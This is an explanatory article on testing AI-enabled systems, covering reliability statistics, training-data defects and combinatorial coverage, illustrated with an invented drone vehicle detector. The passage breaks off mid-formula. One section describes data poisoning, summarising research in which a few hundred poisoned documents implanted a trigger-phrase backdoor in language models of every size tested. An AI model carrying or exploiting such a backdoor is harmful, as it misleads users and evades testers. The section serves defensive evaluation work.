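# Risk-Informed Testing of AI-Enabled Systems: Data Quality, Opacity and Non-Determinism

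## What testing establishes, and how AI components differ

Test and evaluation is how engineers find out, before and after a system enters service, what it can do, where it fails and whether the risk of using it is acceptable. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging what those data mean for its use. Engineers have done this for aircraft, medical devices and software for decades. An AI-enabled system has at least one component, the AI component, that learned its behaviour from data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Several assumptions behind the usual methods do not hold for these components. Much of the literature on this problem comes from defence organisations, but the methods it describes apply to any system with an AI component.

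The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which advises the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence of testing. In developmental testing, which accompanies design, engineers test parts, then subsystems, then the combined hardware and software, to find faults and check the product against its technical specification. In operational testing, representative users try the complete system under realistic conditions, and testers measure whether those users can do the job with it. For aircraft, the two phases did not overlap, and a system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing.

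Verification and validation both apply throughout this sequence. Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, while validating it means checking that it serves its purpose. A camera can meet every specified figure for resolution and speed and still be useless to operators who needed to see through haze but did not include that in the specification.

Every test also needs what testers call an oracle. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, defines the oracle as whatever decides whether a test run succeeded. A few lines of code can check the output of a program that sorts numbers, but the oracle for a photograph of a vehicle is usually a person who looked at the picture and labelled it.

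Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish testing to find and remove defects from testing to gain confidence in the software as it stands. These goals can be very different. Strigini and Littlewood cite an analysis of field data in which about 30% of the faults would each have caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove many such faults without benefiting users.

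Developers most often build AI components through supervised learning. They collect examples, each labelled with the right answer, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The parameters are numbers, and a vision model can have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Other models find patterns in unlabelled data, or learn by making sequences of choices towards a goal (reinforcement learning).

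Developers usually split their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and settings, which has little to do with validation in the testers' sense. They hold back the test set until the end, and the score on it estimates how well the chosen model will do on new examples of the same kind. If they repeatedly adjust the model based on its test set results, the score starts to overestimate how well it will do.

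The example used throughout is an invented drone with a camera and a learned model that must find vehicles on the ground and classify each as a car, van, truck or bus. It must work over four terrains (town, desert, forest and snow), at three light levels (day, dusk and night) and from three viewing angles (overhead, oblique and low). With the four vehicle types, that makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. A trial is one pass over one vehicle, and it succeeds if the model reports the vehicle with the right type. Measuring false alarms requires separate trials with no vehicle in view.

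### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the buyer of the invented detector wants evidence that it succeeds on at least 99% of passes. The simplest demonstration is to run a fixed number of trials, n, and accept the detector only if none fails. If the true reliability per trial is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The tester wants a system that just misses the target to have little chance of passing by luck, so n must be large enough that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives

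n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, the number is 2,995. Jose (2023), who calls the formula the success run theorem, gives 59 for 95% reliability at the same confidence. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is always close to three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so each additional nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials.

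The 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass a detector worse than the target at most one time in twenty. To give a probability that this particular detector is good enough, the tester must start from a prior belief and update it with the test results. Strigini and Littlewood use a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, and find that 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 1,000 takes 4,602 trials without a failure, or 6,635 trials in total if one fails.

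Demonstrating high reliability can require more tests than anyone can run in the field. According to Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a claim of one failure in a million, at 99% confidence, requires 4.61 million successful tests. That is feasible for a small embedded program, which his test environment could run at 320 cases per second on each processor core, but not for test flights of a drone.

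An honest estimate of a component's failure rate is useful even when the rate is poor. In Ashmore's example, a software component and a mechanical one back each other up, while a third part has no backup and a failure rate of one in 100,000. If analysts assume that the software almost never fails, the third part looks like the weak spot. But if the evidence supports a failure rate no better than one in 100 for the software, and the mechanical component is no better, the pair fails together about once in 10,000 (assuming independent failures). That is ten times as often as the third part, so the money for improvements should go to the pair.

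All of this arithmetic rests on four assumptions, and learned components put pressure on each.

Strigini and Littlewood ask testers to draw trials with the same probabilities that the various inputs have in service, which they call the operational profile. If operators will fly the invented detector over snow on a third of their missions, but only 2% of the trials involve snow, then 299 successes are evidence about a different pattern of use. When the data are poorly characterised, testers cannot tell whether the trials match the profile. Data drift, a change in the inputs after testing, makes the trials less representative of later use. Testing to an operational profile was already established practice for conventional software in 2021, when *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* described it as still in its infancy for learned components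 and identified only two recent works that explicitly considered the profile.

The trials must also be independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. Three hundred video frames of one parked truck are closer to a single trial than to 300. Unexamined data is a problem here too, because near-duplicates get counted as separate trials. It is less clear how much the independence assumption matters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used the example of a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that the assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. The results in the companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), are more mixed. The assumption makes almost no difference in some assessments, but its effect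 is too large to ignore in others.

The formula also assumes a fixed system. The 299 successes apply only to the model that the testers flew. If the developer retrains it, or it keeps learning in service, a change known as model drift, the count strictly starts again from zero. Non-determinism, the variation in outputs when the stated inputs and settings are the same, is a subtler problem. The formula still works if each trial is a fresh run drawn from use, because R then averages over the random variation as well. But testers can no longer assume that the detector will handle an image correctly because it did so once, and they may be unable to repeat a failure to study it.

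Finally, testing requires someone to know the correct answer. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), a set of slides by a US research organisation, treats image recognition as a task with a ground truth to test against and places the greater burden in the variety of cameras and other sensors. Even so, the people labelling images must settle questions that no document addresses, such as whether a pickup with a covered bed is a car or a truck. The tester then scores the system against implied requirements that nobody has reviewed. Concept drift, a change in the correct output for a given input, makes old labels wrong. Strigini and Littlewood correct for an imperfect oracle, the means of judging whether outputs are correct, by multiplying the failure probability by the share of failures that the oracle catches. If the people checking the invented detector catch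 only 80% of its mistakes, the number of trials needed rises from 299 to 373.

A model is opaque when people cannot work out from its parameters why it gives an output. Opacity does not directly contradict any of the four assumptions, and testers can still count an opaque model's successes. But they cannot inspect the model to see whether 40 successes depend on one coincidental cue in the background, and they have little basis for inferring from the trials they ran how it would perform in others.

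### Between the test points

Testers constantly have to infer from the trials they ran how a system would perform in trials they did not run. If 299 trials are spread evenly across the hypothetical detector's 144 combinations, each combination gets about two. Suppose the detector misses every van in snow at dusk from a low angle and makes no other errors. If all combinations are equally common in use, its reliability is 143/144, or 99.3%. The claim of 99% is then true, and the detector has about a 12% chance of completing 299 random trials without a failure. Showing 99% reliability separately in every combination would take 144 × 299 = 43,056 trials, all successful.

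With physical systems, testers avoid such numbers by interpolating: they measure at chosen points and infer what happens in between. The formal version, design of experiments, selects the points so that a few trials reveal the effects of many factors. The Department of Defense explains that this method assumes the response is continuous and the scatter at the tested points bounds the error between them. An aircraft mostly behaves that way within limits of altitude, speed and weather. It does not near the speed of sound, but testers can predict this from physics. For most learned models, they have no theory that predicts where behavior will change sharply. A small change in the input can change the output abruptly, and unacceptable results can occur intermittently anywhere in the range of conditions. The invented detector might succeed at noon and at dusk but fail at four in the afternoon.

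The department's test office states the general condition on its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. For a system with many possible states, comprehensive testing is feasible only if testers can describe the performance envelope, the limits within which the system works acceptably, and so interpolate inside the tested region and extrapolate beyond it. Hence the conclusion in the 2025 guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The department gives five reasons:

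- model outputs are unpredictable in practice;
- models react to small changes in input;
- some models are complex and opaque;
- their parameter spaces have very many dimensions;
- their outputs depend in complex ways on the training data.

It adds that developers change these systems so fast that testers rarely have a settled configuration to work on.

"Comprehensive" testing, as the term is used here, need not cover every possible input. Ashmore found exhaustive testing feasible for some small programs. Three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags have about 134 million possible settings, which a 32-core machine can run through in a day. A single greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 2.5 million bits, which makes exhaustive testing infeasible, as it is for conventional software with large inputs. But testers of conventional software can often read the code, find the thresholds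 at which its behaviour changes and place tests on either side of them. They cannot find those thresholds by reading a model's hundreds of millions of parameters.

Abrupt behaviour does not invalidate the 299-trial demonstration, because a random sample from real use does not require the system to behave smoothly. It does weaken inferences about conditions that the sample hardly covered. The department therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may still work for the average. For the worst case, it proposes a deliberate search for failures, in which each result guides the choice of the next input. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the guidebook, expect evaluation to extend beyond the conditions that testers tried, which means relying more on judgement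 and less on measurement.

### Different lists of the differences

Appendix B of *AI RMF 1.0*, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the fullest inventory. It lists 14 risks that NIST considers new or greater in AI than in traditional software. The table includes all 14 but groups them under headings that are not NIST's.

| Source of risk | Items in NIST's list |
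|---|---|
| Poorly characterised data | Data that misrepresent the context of use, with missing ground truth or harmful bias; heavy dependence on large and complex training data |
| Drift | Changes during training that fundamentally alter performance; datasets that are stale or detached from their original context; more frequent maintenance because of data, model or concept drift |
| Opacity | Scale and complexity, up to trillions of decision points; greater opacity, together with concerns about reproducibility; failure modes of large pre-trained models that are hard to predict |
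| Non-determinism | Greater statistical uncertainty and reproducibility problems from the use of pre-trained models |
| Testing itself | Underdeveloped testing standards and documentation; difficulty in testing regularly or knowing what to test; side effects that nobody can predict or detect beyond statistical measures |
| Outside the scope of performance testing | Privacy risks from combining data; the environmental cost of computation |

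Implied requirements have no row because NIST has no item for them; its nearest item is the difficulty of knowing what to test. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) condenses NIST's list to data quality, the nature of AI models, AI use and the sufficiency of tests. It also presents a MITRE list that does include implied requirements, along with non-determinism and the adequacy of tests. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) has seven headings and counts the missing oracle and the size of the input space as separate problems.

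The division into poorly characterised data, implied requirements, drift, opacity and non-determinism is one of several, and its categories overlap. Stale data could be classed as a data problem or as drift, and reproducibility could be classed under opacity or non-determinism. The division is useful in practice because the five call for different remedies.

### The case that AI testing is software testing

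Some testers doubt that AI needs its own testing discipline. Writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are software and that testing them belongs within a framework engineers have used for more than four decades. They address three supposed novelties in turn.

Safety risk is an old problem in software. In 1986 a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, led to several deaths from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Such errors are hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a line of code. The need for robustness in unfamiliar situations is also old, and car braking software is one example. Ordinary software is also unpredictable. In 2021 a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that changing a byte or so of the input could give an attacker control of the machine. Spring and Bawa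 also cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide the non-trivial properties of every program's behaviour. They accept that AI needs some adaptation, but see no difference "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach", and they worry that organisations will waste effort on parallel test processes.

Much of established software testing applies to AI, and defence testers agree. The Department of Defense regards AI that consists of hand-written rules, such as expert systems, as "just software" that standard methods can test. Much of the old practice also carries over to learned components. Lanus and colleagues keep tests of the separate parts and of the integrated whole, metrics that follow from system requirements, and security and safety testing. MITRE advises programmes to test the model as a subsystem, then run formal developmental and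 operational testing as before. Even the newer techniques are often adapted from traditional ones. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as mirroring an image of a bus, and checks whether the output changes. This method works without an oracle, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues list it among those that researchers adapted from traditional software testing.

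The disagreement arises partly because the two sides address different levels. Spring and Bawa claim similarity in strategy and operations and leave the tactics open, whereas the Department of Defense is worried about the tactics, namely which points to test and what the results allow testers to conclude about the rest. The CISA argument offers little help with those questions. Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but engineers do prove properties of particular programs, especially ones they wrote with proof in mind. The braking example assumes that designers can state what the software should do, so that testers can check the real system against their intentions, but nobody stated what makes a van a van for the invented detector. The National Academies committee takes a middle position, holding that the Air Force is not starting from scratch but that existing procedures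 do not carry over directly.

AI components differ from the Therac-25 software in how faults are repaired. Once engineers understood the Therac-25's race condition, they could change the code that caused it, but a developer whose detector misses vans in snow has no such line to change. The usual remedy is to add images and retrain. This produces a new model, and the old model's 299 successes are not test results for the new one.

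## Knowing what is in the training data

If a detector misses vans in snow, adding pictures of them to the training set is sensible provided the set has too few. If it already has thousands, the problem has another cause. Engineers need to examine the data separately from the model to tell which is the case. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) observe in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft white paper for NIST, that many AI systems run a single algorithm whose behaviour the training data "program". Engineers therefore have the same reason to review the data as they have to review the source code of a conventional program.

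The model's test score cannot replace this review, because the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set and has the same gaps. If the invented detector's collection has no images of snow, the model is neither trained nor tested on snow, so it can score 99% and still be useless on winter flights. Reviewers can also check the data before the model is built, when problems cost less to fix. If the contract gives access, a buyer can sometimes examine the data even without rights to the model's inner workings.

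### What each defect does

How wrong labels affect a model and its test depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Scattered errors in the training data often do little harm, because a model that sees many correct examples tends to average them out. In the test set, they lower a good model's score. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without an apparent failure. Patterned errors that appear in both sets raise the score instead. For example, if labellers wrongly call every covered pickup a truck, the model learns the mistake as an implied requirement and the scorer counts it as correct.

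*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known measurement of label errors in test sets, examined ten standard collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged the likely mistakes. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections that needed this check. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for a collection of sketches. In ImageNet, for years the main benchmark for image classifiers, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked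 the examples that the algorithm did not flag.

Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the right answer less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the prevalence of such images in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. Both networks are long out of date, but the effect is still a good reason to check the test labels before choosing between two models with similar scores, especially in field data, which are often noisier than benchmarks.

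When conditions are missing from the training data, the model has to extrapolate to them and may rely on a coincidental pattern. In the slide presentation *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow, because its training set lacked huskies in snow. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image could point to the snow, but finding the cause required examining the data. Gaps in geographic or seasonal coverage can have similar effects. *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) reported that models trained on satellite images from particular continents or seasons varied widely in performance on others.

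Over-represented conditions bias the model towards the common answer. The Department of Defense uses the term "giraffing" for one version of this, in which a model identifies giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. If 90% of the vehicles in the invented collection are cars, a model that labels every vehicle a car will be 90% accurate on a test set with the same mix. Scoring each vehicle type separately would show that the model gets every other type wrong.

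Leakage means that information from the test set was used in training. For example, a drone might film a parked truck for ten seconds, and a program might assign the frames at random to the training and test sets. The model can then recognise that truck in the test images, so the score overstates how well it will find trucks it has never seen. Developers who trust the score may also choose the candidate model that memorises best. They can avoid this by splitting the data by flight, so that all frames from one flight go into the same set.

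Synthetic data, such as rendered images or altered photographs, can fill gaps that are expensive to fill by flying. A model trained on synthetic data will work in the field only if the relationships it learns to rely on also hold there, and the Department of Defense notes that developers and operators usually don't know in advance which relationships those are. If the rendering software gives every vehicle a crisp shadow, the detector may learn to find shadows and still score well on test images from the same software. Synthetic images can still help if used carefully. In experiments on detecting aircraft, IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness* found that synthetic images adapted to resemble real ones helped more with rare aircraft types than with common ones. The evidence for that trend is weak because the fitted lines explained only about a tenth of the variation between types.

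Testers can use principal components analysis to compare synthetic images with real ones. They first turn each image into a list of numbers, for example by taking the outputs of an inner layer of an existing vision model. The analysis finds the direction in which these lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The Department of Defense suggests analyzing the real and synthetic data separately, and treating very different results as a sign of a flaw in how the developer generated the synthetic set.

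Similar results are weaker evidence that the two sets match. The analysis subtracts each set's average first, so two sets with the same spread around different centres produce identical components. Plotting both sets on the same axes reveals such a shift. *Meta Learning for Few Shot Land Cover Classification* (2020) plots real images this way and shows that a vision model represents cropland differently in Angola, Poland, Brazil and Mali, although the label is the same. Even a shared plot of the first few components can hide a small but important difference, such as the edge of a shadow. The guidebook therefore also advises watching during training for a growing gap between performance on real and synthetic inputs.

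When testers do not know where the data came from, they cannot rule out any of these defects. They may not know when or where the pictures were taken, or whether the developer's starting model was trained on images now in the test set. The test score may be accurate, but nobody can show that it measures performance on new examples.

Deliberate poisoning is the hardest defect to detect from test results. An attacker plants training examples that create a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor in the hypothetical detector might make it ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. This would not affect the test score unless a test image happened to show that marking.

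Poisoning may also take fewer examples than researchers had assumed. Earlier work measured the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Smaller experiments with other backdoors, including some introduced when adapting a finished model, also suggested that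 success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. In one of these experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Those results are evidence against the idea that enough clean data will cancel out the effect of a few bad examples. However, they concern only language models, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant. Many current models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiments do not settle whether the number of bad examples needed stays constant at that scale.

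### Sound data, suitable data and approved uses

The Department of Defense groups the checks on data into verification, validation and accreditation.

Verification establishes whether the data are sound enough to train and test a model. Testers check that the examples and labels are correct, that formats and scales are consistent, and that the data are sufficient in quantity and variety. They also look for signs of poisoning and unwanted bias. Much of this is ordinary exploratory work with histograms and similar plots, which can reveal outliers, duplicates and formatting errors.

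Validation checks whether the data suit the mission. The data should cover the conditions in which the system will operate, with labels for every feature that matters to its users. They should also reflect how often things occur, both separately and together.

Accreditation is a formal approval of the data for particular uses. Whoever grants it has to judge which tests and missions the data could support, and whether performance beyond them would decline gradually or fail suddenly. Suppose the invented collection is free of errors but has no snow, no night scenes in towns and no overhead views at dusk. It would pass verification but fail validation for the full operational domain. An authority could still accredit it for desert and forest missions, on condition that operators avoid overhead views at dusk.

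The boundaries between these checks are not always clear. The guidebook counts unwanted bias under verification and poor representation under validation, although poor representation often causes unwanted bias. Jordan and Sparrow match the three checks to steps in preparing the data. Verification applies to cleaning, transforming and normalising; validation to sampling and partitioning; and accreditation to the test partition for a particular application. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, a departmental instruction already required all three checks for data, but no official guidance explained how to comply.

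A data card is a short document that gives testers a starting point. According to the guidebook, it should state where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the examples and labels look like, every transformation and synthetic addition, and any known limitations. The owner or provider of the data writes the card, so testers should check what it says. MITRE wants them to review and verify the cards throughout development. A card for the invented detector could truthfully list four terrains but omit that all the snow pictures come from one morning. Lanus and colleagues propose also listing which combinations of conditions the data contain and which are missing. This would make such an omission easier to notice. Agreed formats would help too. NIST (2026) lists training-data practices and transparency about data among the areas where others have called urgently for standards.

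Independent test data are needed because the developer's collection may be wrong in ways that its own test portion cannot reveal. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, and may divide that portion again to give an outside organisation its own set. The Department of Defense recommends checking that the portions are statistically similar. Similarity makes the score a fair measure of what the model learned from the collection, but it also means that the portions have similar gaps. Outside testers therefore need some data that they collected themselves, from the conditions of use, and kept away from the developer. According to the guidebook, the testing community is expected to insist on being the authority that accredits any data reserved for independent tests.

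### Measuring coverage

Validation requires measuring how much of the operational domain the data contain. Combinatorial coverage does this by measuring which values of different factors, such as terrain and light level, occur together. Counting images does not help much, since a million pictures of desert at noon include none taken at dusk. Counting the values of each factor separately is better, but a dataset can include every terrain and every light level and still have no picture of a town at night.

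The idea comes from software testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which most software failures depended on one or two conditions, progressively fewer on three or more, and almost none on more than six. Testers could therefore catch most faults by trying every small combination of conditions at least once, rather than every complete combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare machine learning datasets.

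To apply it, testers list the factors that matter and divide each into a limited number of values. They choose a combination size t, usually two, and work out the set Uₜ of all valid combinations of t values from different factors. Dₜ is the set of those combinations that occur at least once in the dataset D. The coverage is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of combinations in the set.

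The invented detector has four factors, which form six pairs of factors and 73 pairs of values. The table shows the coverage of the flawed collection, assuming it lacks only snow, night scenes in towns and overhead views at dusk.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs in the data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type and terrain | 16 | 12 | All four types in snow |
| Vehicle type and light | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
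| Vehicle type and viewing angle | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
| Terrain and light | 12 | 8 | Snow at all three light levels; town at night |
| Terrain and viewing angle | 12 | 9 | Snow from all three angles |
| Light and viewing angle | 9 | 8 | Overhead at dusk |
| All | 73 | 61 | 12 pairs |

Ten pairs are missing because the data contain no snow, and the other two gaps account for one each, so coverage is 61 of 73 pairs, or 84%. Kuhn and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest figure for any group of factors, here 67% for terrain and light, because a good average can hide a poorly covered group.

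A deployment rarely involves the whole operational domain, so a second measure compares the training data with the data from a particular use. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the definition. If S is the training set and T the operational set, the set difference is

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

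where Tₜ \ Sₜ means the combinations that occur in T but not in S. The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the operational data, and 1 if they contain none. Order matters, because SDCCₜ(S, T) measures how much of the training data the operation leaves unused.

Suppose one customer flies the invented detector only over desert and forest, at every light level and from every angle. That use involves 53 pairs, and the training data lack one of them, overhead at dusk, for a difference of 2%. A second customer flies only over snow, which involves 43 pairs, of which the data lack 11, for a difference of 26%. That figure understates the problem, because every image from those flights contains snow and therefore at least three pairs missing from the training data. The measure counts distinct pairs, not how often they occur, so testers should also report the share of operational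 images with at least one missing pair, which is 100% for the second customer.

### What pairs leave out

Full pairwise coverage is a weak requirement. Sixteen well-chosen images would include all 73 pairs for the invented detector, but they would contain only 16 of the 144 complete combinations, and no one would expect a model to learn from so few images. Coverage also falls as the combinations get larger. The flawed collection includes 84% of pairs, 72% of triples and at most 58% of complete combinations. Real test sets show the same decline. Kuhn and colleagues cite an analysis of tests that engineers at Bombardier Transportation had written by hand. On average, those tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

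Some failures occur only when more than two conditions combine. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two reports of automated driving failures. In one, a camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky, which involves two conditions. In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle, rain and the direction of the sun, which involves three. Training data could contain every pair of those three conditions without containing all three together.

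Testers can raise t to three or four, which gives them more combinations to cover, but they must still assume that failures come from small combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial methods spread tests across interactions without modelling how those interactions affect the model. The NIST studies support the assumption for conventional software, where a fault that depends on two conditions usually appears whenever both are present. A learned model may need many examples of a combination before it handles it reliably, but a combination such as a bus at night counts as covered whether the data contains one picture of it or a thousand.

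The result also depends on how testers define the factors, a point that *M³-Test* (2026) makes about tests of models that answer questions about images. If the testers of the invented detector merge terrain and light into one factor called "scene", with 12 values, there are 96 pairs and the same collection includes 65 of them, so coverage falls from 84% to 68%. A contract that requires "90% pairwise coverage" means little unless it lists the factors and their values. The calculation also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as dust on the lens.

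### Whether coverage predicts failure

Cody and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and then tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Their four factors were the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and where the image fell on a map of the data made by a separate network. At each angle, the model did worse on images with at least one pair of factor values that was absent from training. At 30 degrees, it classified 51% of these images correctly, against 76% of the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 18% and 49%. Missing pairs helped to identify difficult images, but the model also misclassified about half of the 45-degree images that had no missing pairs, so the presence of every pair in training did not mean that the model was reliable.

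The scores for whole datasets are less encouraging. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10%. A tester would naturally check this measure before a deployment. The opposite measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily from 4 to 28%, but that relationship disappeared in early experiments that left out the map. Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting a claim that coverage has no correlation with errors on natural inputs. They do show that a correlation can exist, but it depended on including a factor that was sensitive to the change.

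A 2024 presentation by Lanus and colleagues gives a more realistic example, using overhead images of aircraft in California. A model did worse when it was moved from Southern to Northern California, but a model moved the other way did not. The southern data contained 88% of the combinations in the northern data, while the northern data contained 98% of those in the southern data. Performance fell where coverage was lower, as the measure would predict, but this is only one pair of regions.

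Further experiments on aircraft images systematically included and excluded conditions to test which ones affected performance. Biome, hour of day and image resolution had statistically significant effects. The camera's angle from vertical did not, and the result for season was mixed. The developers of the invented detector chose viewing angle as one of their four factors, so they would want to run the same kind of experiment before devoting flights to it. Coverage can also guide the choice of images for retraining. Lanus and colleagues report an earlier study in which a few images that filled gaps between old and new data improved a retrained model more than the same number of randomly chosen images.

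More recently, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination occurred, instead of only whether it did, and trained several classical learning algorithms on an open dataset. Uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it. The study was a pilot, but it gives little support to the common advice to balance the data and collect more of it.

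*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tested whether simple data statistics predict individual errors on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate short commands into sequences of actions. How often a command's concepts appeared in training, individually or together, was only weakly associated with whether the model got the command right. A score based on the trained model's internal representations of those concepts ranked likely failures better in every setting compared. If this result holds more widely, reviewing the data can find gaps, but predicting which inputs will fail also requires examining the model.

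These studies all used benchmarks or existing image collections, and none tracked a fielded system to see whether its data scores predicted its failures in service, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Until someone does, a low coverage score is a good reason to collect data or restrict use, but testers should not run fewer performance tests because the score is high.

### Training sets too large to inspect

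The methods described so far suit a collection that a team can label by terrain and time of day. Many current models first learn from billions of web pages or images that nobody has looked through and that have no agreed list of factors. On this view, characterising the training data is a reasonable requirement for a small vehicle detector but impossible for a large general model.

The objection is largely right for rare and deliberate defects. The largest training runs by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged about 1,680 tokens, the training data contained some 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have had less than a 2% chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read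 nearly 1.9 million, and would still have had to recognise the poison. Controls on where data come from are more promising than inspection for such defects.

Sampling can rule out common defects even in a very large collection, because the size of the sample matters far more than the size of the collection. As with failure-free trials, if 2,995 randomly chosen documents all lack a given defect, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 documents in the collection have it, whether the collection holds a million documents or a trillion. Programs can also count things that people cannot. *How Dataset Diversity Impacts AI Model Performance* (fewshot, 2025), a research paper reposted on HackerNoon, describes an analysis of concept frequencies in collections including LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images. The analysis found that frequency had an important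 effect on performance and that rare concepts needed disproportionately more data. This is consistent with the weak associations in *Adversarial Concept Search*, since frequency can affect average performance on a concept without identifying the particular inputs that fail.

A buyer can also start from the operational domain instead of the training data. The hypothetical detector's domain has 73 pairs of values even if its developer started from a model trained on the whole web. Testers can measure how well the additional training images and their own test set cover those pairs without examining the original web data. They still cannot rule out leakage, because any picture that was online may have been in that data. The safest test images are therefore ones that the testers took themselves after the developer finished training.

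## Requirements set by data instead of documents

Test images that no developer has seen still need labels, and the labellers decide which answers count as correct. Suppose the only written requirement for the invented detector is "detect vehicles". Many vehicles in the training images are partly hidden by trees or walls, so a supervisor told the labellers to skip any that were more than half hidden. The model then learns not to detect such vehicles. The labelling rule has become an implied requirement, although it appears in no requirements document and the buyer never agreed to it.

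If the testers' labels follow the same rule, the test scores this behaviour as correct. Suppose field footage contains 1,000 vehicles, 200 of them more than half hidden, and the model finds and correctly classifies 792 of the 800 others and none of the 200. Its test score is 792/800, or 99%, although it handles only 79% of all the vehicles. The test also penalises better models. If a rival finds the same 792 vehicles and another 100 that are mostly hidden, the scoring program has no labels for those 100 and counts them as false alarms. About 11% of the rival's reports then look wrong, and the developer will probably discard it.

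### How examples become requirements

In supervised learning, the training program searches for parameters that minimise the average cost of the model's errors on the training examples:

average cost = (1/N) × Σ cost(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

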